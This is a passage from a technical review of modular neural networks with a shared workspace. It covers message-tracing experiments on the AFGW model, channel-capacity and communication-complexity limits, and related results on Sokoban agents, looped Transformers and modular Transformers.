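The summary of VanRullen's project on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, presents the noise selector and the addition router as uses of the same attention mechanism. However, the selector responds to the contents of the sources, while the router follows an instruction. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues tested the selector only on static data and call processing over several time steps a logical next goal. A selector like theirs could let the addition network choose its next operation based on the result so far.

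## A language model whose messages can be traced

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's addition network is easy to follow because its designers knew what each module did. When modules learn what to send, an observer has to work out which module computed what. In November 2026, He and Wu presented AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with 6.9 million parameters in which an observer can do this. It has four recurrent modules, connected only through a workspace. Training corrects only the words of the final answer and doesn't specify what the modules' messages should contain.

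AFGW's workspace is not especially narrow. Each broadcast holds 640 numbers and each module's state holds 192, so one broadcast is 83% as large as all four states combined. VanRullen and Kanai had proposed a much smaller workspace. AFGW's messages can be traced mainly because few routes connect the modules and the designers know all of them.

### Where is the football?

Each input describes a world of four people, four objects and four locations. Some records link an object to its holder, such as the football to Jeff, and others link a person to a location, such as Jeff to the room. One module, the binding reader, can read only the records of who holds what, and another, the location reader, can read only the records of where people are. The other two modules have no records and only compete for the workspace.

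Answering "Where is the football?" requires both kinds of record. The type of question determines which module answers, in this case the location reader. He and Wu call the answering module the "receiver" and the module that holds the missing fact the "source".

The model runs four rounds for each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, starting from blank states. In each round, the two readers look up records in their own memories, using queries that depend on the question, the module's state and the current broadcast. Every module then updates its state in the manner of a GRU and writes a message. The next broadcast is the weighted sum

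b = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

where the p's are the four messages. A softmax over the four modules and an empty option sets the weights, so they can add up to less than 1.

| Round | Broadcast received | Binding reader | Location reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Can find that Jeff holds the football | Does not yet know whom to look up |
| 2 | Messages from round 1 | Can send Jeff's name again | Can look up Jeff if the name has arrived |
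| 3 | Messages from round 2 | Can send Jeff's name again | Can look up Jeff if the name has arrived |
| 4 | Messages from round 3 | Writes a message that nothing reads | Looks up Jeff, finds "room" and answers |

Two rounds would be enough in principle. In the trained models, the message from round 3 has the most influence, because it shapes the receiver's final read from its records.

The part of the network that produces words receives the question, the answer so far, and the receiver's final state and last lookup. It has no direct access to the workspace, so a message can affect the answer only through the receiver.

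### Three possible answers

The modules can get the right answer in two ways. In recombination, the binding reader sends "Jeff" and the location reader looks up where Jeff is. In relay, the message already contains "room" and the location reader only passes it on.

Accuracy cannot distinguish these, because both give "room". Cutting the channel doesn't help either, because the network fails without its messages in both cases. Swapping in a message from another input can also be inconclusive. Suppose the second input differs only in that Bill, who is in the hospital, has the football. Both a relayed message and a message containing Bill's name would make the receiver answer "hospital".

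He and Wu solve this by choosing a second input, the donor, in which the locations differ too.

| | Holder of the football | Jeff's location | Bill's location | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | Jeff | Room | Hospital | Room |
| Donor input | Bill | – | Kitchen | Kitchen |

They run the model on the original input but replace the binding reader's round-3 message with the one it wrote for the donor input. If the receiver ignores the message, it still outputs "room". If it relays the donor's answer, it outputs "kitchen". If it takes Bill's name from the message and looks Bill up in its own memory, it outputs "hospital", which is not the correct answer for either input.

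*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) had already applied the same principle to pretrained models. Its swap tests gave three possible retrieval mechanisms different values, so the output would show which one had the most influence. He and Wu add a check on four small networks they built, two that could only relay and two that could only recombine. The transplant identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

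The four main AFGW models correctly answered 2,006 of 2,048 questions that needed both memories (98%). After the transplant, they gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. They gave the donor's answer in 1.0% and the original answer in 0.7%. Replacing a message with itself, or replacing the round-4 message that nothing reads, changed no answers.

The design partly determines this result, because the binding reader cannot read any locations. To relay an answer, it would first have to receive the location reader's records through the workspace. A broadcast of 640 numbers may be large enough to carry them, but sending a name is much simpler. Tests in which one module can read both memories are more informative.

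Most of the message's effect comes from the part that represents words. Of the 640 numbers in a message, 512 hold a blend of word representations that the module has read from its records. Transplanting only these 512 gave the recombined answer in 1,741 of the 2,048 cases, while transplanting only the other 128 gave it in 41. The design gives modules a built-in way to send a name, which may make their messages easier to interpret than those of a workspace whose vectors have no link to words.

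### Switching the workspace off

Setting every broadcast to zero lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that need both memories. Accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one memory, so the intervention did not simply break the model.

The large loss overstates how much information the receiver lacks. The best possible guesser that saw only the question and the receiver's records would be right 46% to 53% of the time, but with the workspace off the models were right only 21% to 27%. About 23 to 29 points of the loss therefore arise because the models fail to use information the receiver still has. He and Wu take this as evidence that the dependence is learned. The same failure would also be expected in a network whose workspace had never been empty after the first round of such a question.

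### Changing what the receiver looks up

A message can affect the answer by changing the receiver's queries, and therefore which record it looks up, or by changing the receiver's state directly. He and Wu separated these two effects by controlling the broadcast and the queries independently in the last round.

| Broadcast | Queries | Recombined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.4% |
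| Transplanted | Transplanted | 97.2% |
| Transplanted | Original | 0.4% |
| Original | Transplanted | 97.2% |

Restoring the original queries while keeping the transplanted message brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing the changed queries with the original message in place reproduced the transplant's output, also in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Changing the queries is therefore necessary and sufficient for nearly all of the message's effect. Random changes of the same size left most of the effect intact, so the effect depends on the direction of the change.

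The changed queries specify a particular person. Installing only the queries from a second donor input, in which Cara got the football, made the model answer with Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the intervention. This intervention provides causal evidence, which attention weights alone do not.

The message thus acts as a key for looking up a record. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a similar account of how pretrained models track what characters in a story believe. In that account, the model copies a pointer to each piece of information and later follows it to find the answer.

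The concentration on the last lookup depends on AFGW's design, which feeds that lookup directly into the words the model produces. He and Wu trained four models without that direct connection and transplanted the messages from the first three rounds. For unfamiliar combinations of object, person and location, restoring only the last queries undid 487 of 547 changes, while restoring the queries from rounds 2 to 4 undid 546. The models still used messages to choose records but spread the lookups over several rounds.

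A broadcast should also be useful to several modules at once. In a separate version of the model, one source sent messages containing a person's name to three receivers, which used the name to look up the person's location, color and access rights, respectively. Replacing a single message made all three receivers give answers that combined the new message with their own stored facts in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the replacement.

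### The same architecture as a relay

He and Wu next let one module read both memories. In four models this was the source, so it could have computed the answer and sent it. In four others it was the receiver, which could have answered without any message. All eight models still recombined in 97% of cases. Their training began with practice at looking up single facts, which might have favored this outcome, but eight more models trained without this stage also recombined.

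A change in the training data reversed the result. He and Wu trained two models in which the source could read both memories and the last lookup had no direct connection to the output. For one model, they randomly scrambled the receiver's records in every training question that needed both memories. In the football example, the receiver's memory might place Jeff in the kitchen while the source's copy correctly placed him in the room, so only the source could find the right answer. During testing, both models had correct records in both modules.

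| Out of 512 cases | Trained with scrambled records | Trained with correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 511 | 512 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 45 | 121 |
| Donor's answer after the transplant | 511 | 0 |
| Recombined answer after the transplant | 0 | 512 |

The first model relayed, while the second recombined. Altering one module's records confirmed this difference. The first model's answers followed the source's copy in 1,168 of 1,171 cases and never followed the receiver's, while the second model's answers followed the receiver's records in all 1,171. In a separate test with an ordinary message swap, where the donor's answer is also the recombined answer, both models switched to that answer in all 512 cases.

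The query tests also gave different results for the two models. In the relaying model, restoring the receiver's original queries undid none of the 511 changes, because the message did not act through the receiver's memory.

He and Wu say that an observer cannot tell the two models apart by measuring accuracy or cutting the channel. With the workspace off, the relaying model does give fewer correct answers than the other, 45 against 121, probably because its receiver never learned to rely on its own records. But an observer with only one model would have nothing to compare it with, and either result would look like dependence on the workspace.

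Scrambling the records in only a quarter of these questions had nearly the same effect as scrambling all of them. Four models trained this way also relayed, giving the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases, though the two least consistent still recombined in 17 to 44 cases. Modules may therefore start to relay when one has a memory that is usually right but less reliable than another's.

These models are directly relevant to whether a limited channel makes modules specialize. The relaying model and its counterpart have the same modules, connections and bandwidth, but the source does all the reasoning in the relaying model, while the two modules share it in the counterpart, so bandwidth alone cannot explain the difference. A receiver that only passes on answers contributes no knowledge of its own, even though it would appear in a network diagram as a specialist with its own memory.

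### A broadcast that hardly matters

In another model, the broadcast contributed almost nothing. That model also has four recurrent modules, four rounds and competition to write, but a single module reads all the records. The part that produces words can also read the workspace directly, which is not possible in AFGW.

He and Wu trained two copies of this 5.9-million-parameter model on short stories in which people move around and pick things up. Both copies answered every test question correctly, including those about the location of an object someone was carrying. Setting the broadcast to zero for all the modules changed none of 2,048 answers, and neither did replacing it in all four rounds with the broadcast from a question that had a different answer. The one reader found the object's holder, kept the name in its own state and then looked up the holder's location.

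The model still used the workspace. When He and Wu hid it from the part that produces words, 405 of the 2,048 answers became wrong. The workspace had come to store information for the output instead of passing it between modules. Someone who logged its contents could have found information related to the answer and wrongly concluded that the modules were cooperating through it.

The reason for this outcome is less clear. He and Wu attribute it to the single reader and the direct route to the output. But in the four AFGW models whose receiver could read both memories, the receiver could also have answered alone, yet switching off the workspace lowered their scores by 75 percentage points. The story model differs from those models in its task, starting weights, output connection and memory. Changing one of these at a time would show which lets a network work without its broadcast.

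### Routing without competition

Modules in AFGW compete for space in the broadcast, as global workspace theory suggests. To test whether this competition matters, He and Wu trained four models with fixed weights of one fifth for each of the four modules and the empty option. The table compares them with the main models on 2,048 questions.

| | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2,006 | 2,001 |
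| Correct with the workspace off | 488 | 495 |
| Recombined after replacing one message | 1,990 | 1,835 |
| Recombined after replacing the messages from three rounds | 2,001 | 2,001 |

Removing the competition had almost no effect on accuracy, and the models still recombined. The modules therefore do not need competition to use a broadcast in this task.

The weighting of messages affects how easy they are to trace. In a set of AFGW models with less training, the source had 96% to 99.5% of the weight in round 3, so almost everything that reached the receiver came from one known module. With equal weights, each message makes up only a fifth of the possible total, and the modules spread the useful content over more rounds, so an observer who replaced only the round-3 message would miss some of that content's effect.

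AFGW is an easy case for equal weights because only two of its modules have facts to send, and the broadcast is large enough to hold one message with a little of the others mixed in. With 20 knowledgeable modules, equal weights would give each one less than 5% of the total, and their messages might interfere with each other. The experiment also cannot test whether competition helps modules specialize, as the work on image classifiers suggests it does, because the designers chose in advance which module reads which facts.

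### Slots, direct messages and second routes

In an appendix, He and Wu replaced AFGW's single broadcast with a workspace in the style of Goyal and colleagues. It had four slots of 160 numbers each, so the total stayed at 640. Another version used pairwise communication. The table gives the number of recombined answers out of 512 for two models of each design.

| Communication | One message replaced | Messages from three rounds replaced |
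|---|---|---|
| Single broadcast | 332 and 332 | 342 and 345 |
| Four slots | 235 and 213 | 432 and 416 |
| Pairwise | 410 and 399 | – |

All these models trained on eight sets of names instead of the main models' 32, which explains the lower figures for the single broadcast. The single-broadcast models also had different training sets from the other two designs, so the table cannot show which design is most accurate. The comparison within each row is more informative. Replacing one message produced nearly all of the recombined answers with the single broadcast, but only just over half in the slot models.

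Slots keep some of their old contents from round to round, which probably explains why a single message has less influence. An observer has to follow several messages together to trace a result through such a workspace. When He and Wu did so, the query tests held in 99% of the changed cases, so the slot models also used messages to choose which records to read.

Modules in RIMs with a workspace can also exchange information through shared inputs and outputs, but the modules in this test could not. The result therefore shows that modules can recombine through slots, but not that they did so in Goyal and colleagues' experiments.

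The pairwise models may matter more to the argument for a shared workspace. In these models, the query tests held in 898 of 901 changed cases, so messages between modules can be traced without a shared workspace. However, the models have only four modules, so there are few links to examine.

He and Wu also tested models with a second route. They added a learned connection between the two readers and switched the workspace off in half of the training examples, so that the models learned to answer without it. After training, two such models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the broadcast was set to zero. Replacing one message still produced 76 and 134 new recombined answers, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. Setting the broadcast to zero therefore seems to understate how much the workspace affected the answers.

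The result also depended on the type of ablation. Replacing the whole broadcast with one from an unrelated input reduced the number of correct answers by 96 and 84, far more than setting it to zero did. Training had prepared the models for an empty workspace but not for a misleading one. A network can therefore use a channel regularly and still perform well without it.

The same approach worked in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained Transformer. The model first named the owner of an object and then used a table to find that person's locker code. Replacing the internal representation of the name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Changing where the model attended in the table accounted for 70 of the 72 changed outputs. But He and Wu set up the task so that they knew which word carried the message, and finding that word in an ordinary conversation would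 be much harder.

### Workspaces that nobody designed

Other researchers look for a workspace inside language models that have no built-in one. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses a state's average effect on later computation to estimate which words the model is ready to produce. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applies it to two models that run the same layers repeatedly. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times and largely rebuilds its intermediate ideas on each pass. Changing an idea in one pass redirected the answer in 21% to 29% of trials, compared with 38% when the change continued through the last three passes. In Huginn, readings and edits were reliable only over about two repetitions of its recurrent layers. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies Mamba models, which carry a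 recurrent state from one token to the next. In Mamba-2, the lens recovered intermediate ideas better from this state than from the activations passed between layers, on all six kinds of task. One type of edit put a chosen word among the five likeliest next words in 333 of 335 trials. Another produced the right answer to a two-step question in only 7 of 90, although the unedited model had answered just 25 of the original questions correctly. An idea can therefore be readable, and even easy to make the model say, without being available for further reasoning. These models also have no separate modules with known memories, so researchers cannot use the lens to tell which module sent an idea to which.

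### Small worlds and fixed roles

AFGW's clear results depend heavily on its simplicity. Its facts come in fixed sentence patterns, each record has its own encoding, and a short program can calculate the recombined answer exactly. In ordinary text, it is often unclear what answer a model should give if it combines one passage's facts with another's, so there is no precise prediction against which to test the transplant.

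The mechanism extended to somewhat larger worlds. With eight people, objects and locations, the main models answered 973 of 1,024 questions correctly without further training, and a transplant produced the recombined answer in 95% of cases. But these worlds use the same kinds of facts and questions as the smaller ones, so they do not test whether the model can handle a new kind of reasoning.

He and Wu also decided in advance which records each module could read and which module would answer each type of question. This shows exactly what information each module could have used. But the modules do not have to learn how to divide the work or when to answer, which are two of the hardest problems in a learned modular network, so their specialization comes mostly from the design.

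The experiments also did not vary the size of the messages, so they cannot show whether a smaller workspace would make modules recombine more often or make their messages easier to decode. The task needs very little bandwidth. Only one name has to pass from one module to another, and identifying one of four people takes two bits. A broadcast of 640 numbers, at 32 bits each, can hold 20,480 bits, and the modules have three rounds in which to send the name.

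## Tasks that need dense interaction

He and Wu's football questions required only one name to pass between modules. But when many modules need each other's information within a few steps, a narrow channel can impose a limit that training cannot remove. The severity of this limit depends largely on whether the modules all need the same information.

### Counting the messages

Suppose n modules each hold b bits that all the others need. A broadcast reaches every module at once, so the channel has to carry each module's bits only once, for a total of n × b bits. If each module instead has a different b-bit message for every other module, the total is n(n − 1) × b bits. The table shows both cases for 10 modules with 32-bit messages and a channel that carries 64 bits per step.

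| What each module sends | Total | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| The same message to all the others | 10 × 32 = 320 bits | 5 |
| A different message to each of the others | 10 × 9 × 32 = 2,880 bits | 45 |

If the answer is due after ten steps, the common broadcast finishes early, but only 22% of the separate messages arrive in time. A separate link between every pair of modules would deliver all 90 messages in one step, but only because the links together carry 45 times as many bits per step as the shared channel.

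In RIMs, each module provides the same value to every module that reads from it, so pairwise attention is slightly different from having separate links. To send nine different messages, a module would have to pack them all into that one value.

The count also assumes that the modules need every bit. If they only need the average of ten numbers, a single slot can compute it as the modules write to it, because attention with equal weights is an average. The exchange then takes one step.

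Researchers in distributed computing study the same contrast in the congested clique, a model network in which every pair of computers has a link that carries one short message per round. *Optimal Deterministic Routing and Sorting on the Congested Clique* (2012) points out that this network is much more powerful if a computer can send different messages on different links than if it must broadcast the same message to all the others. According to *Survey of Distributed Decision* (2016), the broadcast restriction makes no difference when computers verify a spanning tree, which connects the whole network without loops, but matters a lot when they verify a matching, which pairs computers off.

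### One shared node in a graph network

A virtual node in a graph neural network closely resembles a one-slot workspace. It reads from all the other nodes and sends the same vector back to each of them. Cai, Hy and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection Between MPNN and Graph Transformer*, worked out how large a network with a virtual node must be to imitate one layer of pairwise attention among n nodes with d numbers each.

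| Attention to imitate | Rounds | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant | Constant |
| Full | Constant | Grows as nᵈ |
| Full | Grow with n | Constant |

Linear attention is easy to imitate because every node needs the same information. It replaces the softmax with a product of features φ, so node i receives

φ(qᵢ)ᵀ Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀ Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)

Both sums are the same for every node, so the virtual node can compute them once and broadcast them. Each node then applies its own query. If φ produces m numbers, the broadcast contains (d + 1) × m numbers however many nodes there are. Full attention does not split into shared sums like these, so each node needs its own weighted average.

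The sizes in the table are sufficient but not proven to be minimal, and the last row also requires strong assumptions about the nodes' contents. The second row is practical only for tiny vectors, since 10 nodes with 32 numbers each would give a width on the order of 10³².

In practice, the virtual node did much better than you would expect from these figures. Cai and colleagues found that it outperformed a graph Transformer on a benchmark designed to require long-range interaction. Many tasks that appear to need separate messages for each receiver may not need them. However, nodes in these networks also exchange messages with their neighbors in the graph, so the virtual node doesn't have to carry all the information.

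### A problem that resists compression

Communication complexity is the smallest number of bits that two parties must exchange, in the worst case, to compute a result from inputs they hold separately. It can be far smaller than the size of the inputs. For example, if modules A and B each hold a string of bits, and the task is to determine whether the two strings together contain an odd number of 1s, A only has to send B one bit, the parity of its own string.

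The inner product modulo 2 is much harder:

x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ (mod 2)

The result is 1 if the number of positions where both strings contain a 1 is odd. For x = 1011 and y = 1101, there are two such positions, the first and the fourth, so the result is 0.

If only A sends a message, that message needs n bits. Suppose A sends the same message for two different strings. The strings differ in at least one position, and B's string may have its only 1 there. The correct result then differs between A's two strings, but B cannot tell them apart and must be wrong for one of them. Each of the 2ⁿ possible strings therefore needs its own message, which requires n bits.

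Sending messages both ways hardly reduces the communication needed. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* proves that every protocol needs at least n − 1 bits in the worst case, and nearly as many on average. Allowing errors doesn't reduce it much either. According to *New Limits on Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, two parties that share random bits and only have to do slightly better than guessing still need n bits minus a constant. For 320-bit strings, two modules that must always be right need at least five steps on a 64-bit channel, whatever code they learn.

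In principle, a workspace of 128 numbers at 32 bits each could hold more than ten such strings. But trained networks may use far less of their capacity. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models by dividing the input into an earlier and a later part. In their theory, the model makes a short summary of the earlier part without access to the later part. When it processes the later part, it can use this summary and retrieve a few individual tokens from the earlier part.

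Deciding whether a string of 200 bits contains more 1s than 0s requires a summary of only eight bits. Yet the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that Schnabel and colleagues tested did no better than guessing at this length when they had to answer immediately. These were Transformers from 2025 or earlier, without a workspace, and the researchers do not know what limits them. The result still shows that a network with a large nominal capacity may be unable to use it.

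Fetching can make some problems much easier. A one-way message needs n bits to convey whether two n-bit strings ever have a 1 in the same position, but a reader that can fetch selected tokens needs to find only one such position. Finding one is not enough to compute the inner product, which depends on all such positions.

A workspace makes fetching information slower because a module can read only what is already in the slots. To get anything else, the module must write a request and another module must respond, which takes at least one more step.

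### Parallel experts in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Sokoban with four boxes on a 10×10 board. Each agent consists of parallel modules, or experts, which are convolutional LSTMs that keep the layout of the board in their state.

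To test communication, the researchers used two layers of eight experts, each 32 channels wide, arranged in a ring. Each expert read its own state and the states of a chosen number of preceding neighbors. The agent did best when every expert could read all the others, and its average score fell steadily as each expert read fewer neighbors.

The paper shows the communication radii and scores only in a chart, but its other results give a sense of scale. Two-layer agents with experts of the same width scored 7.3 with six experts per layer and 8.9 with 23, so with full access, the agent with eight probably scored between the two. Another two-layer agent that scored 8.9 solved 92% of the test puzzles.

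The experiment shows the harm from limiting which modules can receive each other's states, not the harm from small messages, so it is not straightforward evidence against a narrow workspace. Anokhin and colleagues added the visible states together and divided by the square root of their number, so the message had the same size at every radius. With full access, every expert received the same sum, much like a broadcast from a single slot about as large as one module's state. That is close to the size VanRullen and Kanai proposed.

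A smaller radius also adds delay. With one visible neighbor, information needs seven layers to reach the last expert in the ring, or three and a half moves at two layers per move. Full access takes one layer. Every expert already receives the whole board, so only the other experts' partial results arrive late, such as a plan for one of the boxes. The learning signal follows the same longer path backward, so harder training may also explain part of the loss.

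### Modular Transformers on Wikipedia text

Predicting the next word can require information from many earlier words, so it should be a demanding test for a narrow channel. Goyal and colleagues tested a workspace on WikiText-103 with TIMs, the Transformers whose layers contain competing modules. The networks had eight layers, and the middle four each contained four modules of 256 numbers.

TIMs with pairwise communication between modules did poorly. Adding a workspace with two slots of 1,024 numbers consistently improved the results, and the best version also used top-k selection to choose two of the four modules. All the networks had similar numbers of weights. The paper's chart of the scores doesn't include a standard Transformer, so dividing the layers into modules may have hurt performance, and the workspace may have recovered only part of the loss. An undivided Transformer could well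 have done better than all three, as it did in the BRIMs experiments when the test images were close to the training size.

The test also did not limit communication between words. In TIMs, introduced in *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms* (2021), attention first passes information between positions in the text, and then the modules at each position exchange information with each other. The workspace replaced only the second step, so information could still pass between words through ordinary attention. The channel between modules was not narrow either, since the two slots held twice as many numbers as the four modules combined.

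### Capacity, delay and training

A narrow channel can lower a network's score because it carries too little information, delivers it too late, or makes the network harder to train, and each cause needs a different test.

If capacity is the problem, widening the slots or allowing more steps before the answer is due should help. If each message already fits into a slot and has to pass through several modules, wider slots will not help, but extra time or a more direct connection will. To test for a training problem, a researcher could train the network with a wide channel and then narrow it gradually. If the network still works, the narrow channel was sufficient, and training from scratch with that channel had failed to find a solution.

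Models with two slots, for example, did badly on the bouncing balls. If the slots had the usual size, together they held 64 numbers, enough to record the position and velocity of 16 balls. The poor result therefore seems more likely to come from a training problem than from a lack of capacity. Delay is not always harmful either, since Li and colleagues' robot controllers did better with delayed messages than with immediate ones.

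### More rounds

Modules can compensate for a narrow channel by communicating several times within each time step. With five rounds per step, the 64-bit channel could carry the 320-bit common broadcast in one step, but the receiver-specific messages would still take nine steps.

In theory, enough rounds can compensate for almost any limit on bandwidth. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a model that writes out intermediate steps can solve any problem a computer can solve, even if it passes on only two bits and fetches three tokens at each step. In the proof, the model imitates a simple computer one operation at a time, which may take an impractical number of steps. In their experiments, about 250 words of reasoning helped only modestly. Without that limit, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash performed very well, but they sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens.

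Extra rounds work only if the information still exists somewhere. In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove that a recurrent network whose memory is too small for its input cannot reliably look up earlier facts, even if it writes out intermediate steps. They also trained small networks to decide whether a graph is a tree. With intermediate steps, Mamba, a recurrent model, quickly lost accuracy as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes. When the networks could search the input again, they were almost perfectly accurate. A workspace network can avoid this problem if its modules retain their own facts, because a module can rewrite its message after another module has overwritten it.

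More rounds can also make training harder. In the Sokoban agents, each layer adds a round of communication between the experts. The table compares agents with 208 experts of the same width, arranged in different numbers of layers. Some agents kept their state between moves, while others started each move with a blank state.

| Layers × experts per layer | Score, state carried over | Score, blank state |
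|---|---|---|
| 1 × 208 | 9.00 | −8.77 |
| 2 × 104 | 9.96 | 1.50 |
| 4 × 52 | 9.94 | 6.23 |
| 8 × 26 | 8.58 | 8.88 |
| 16 × 13 | 8.24 | 9.42 |

Agents that started from a blank state did better with every additional round, because they had to finish their planning within one move. Agents that carried their state over did best with two to four layers. Anokhin and colleagues suggest that deep recurrent networks may be harder to train because learning signals pass through so many updates. Agents with more layers also had fewer experts per layer, so the table does not isolate the effect of the extra rounds.

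Taking more time can partly make up for having fewer rounds on some tasks. The researchers trained probes to read planned moves from two larger agents. The four-layer agent had the more complete plan at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, and both solved more than 98% of the test puzzles. Catching up later would not help on a task where the first move had to be exactly right.

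Rounds also take time to compute because each can start only after the previous one finishes. In a language-model version of the design, two layers of eight experts took 0.43 milliseconds per token, while sixteen layers of one expert took 1.40 milliseconds.

### A second route

Another option is to keep the narrow channel and add a separate connection for the information that does not fit. Wen and colleagues prove that adding a single Transformer layer at the end of a recurrent network removes the lookup problem. With intermediate steps, the combined network can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof does not show whether training would find the solution.

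Networks do not always learn to use a second route. In another version of their second-route test, He and Wu set the strength of the direct connection between AFGW's readers to zero at the start of training. The models could have learned to use the connection but hardly did, and every measure of its use was at most 5 of 512 cases. In the two models trained with the workspace switched off half the time, the direct connection carried about half of the transferred information in one and about a third in the other.

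The connection was of little use in AFGW, because the workspace could easily hold a name. A better test would give each module private facts that all the others need, then increase the number of facts until they no longer fit in the workspace. If a second route raised accuracy only beyond that point, the workspace's limited capacity would be the likely reason.

A second route can also lower accuracy, as it did in Goyal and colleagues' test of answering questions about pictures. Even when the second route helps, an observer has to monitor it too. He and Wu could measure how much of the effect came through each route only by replacing the messages on each one separately, which requires knowing that both routes exist.
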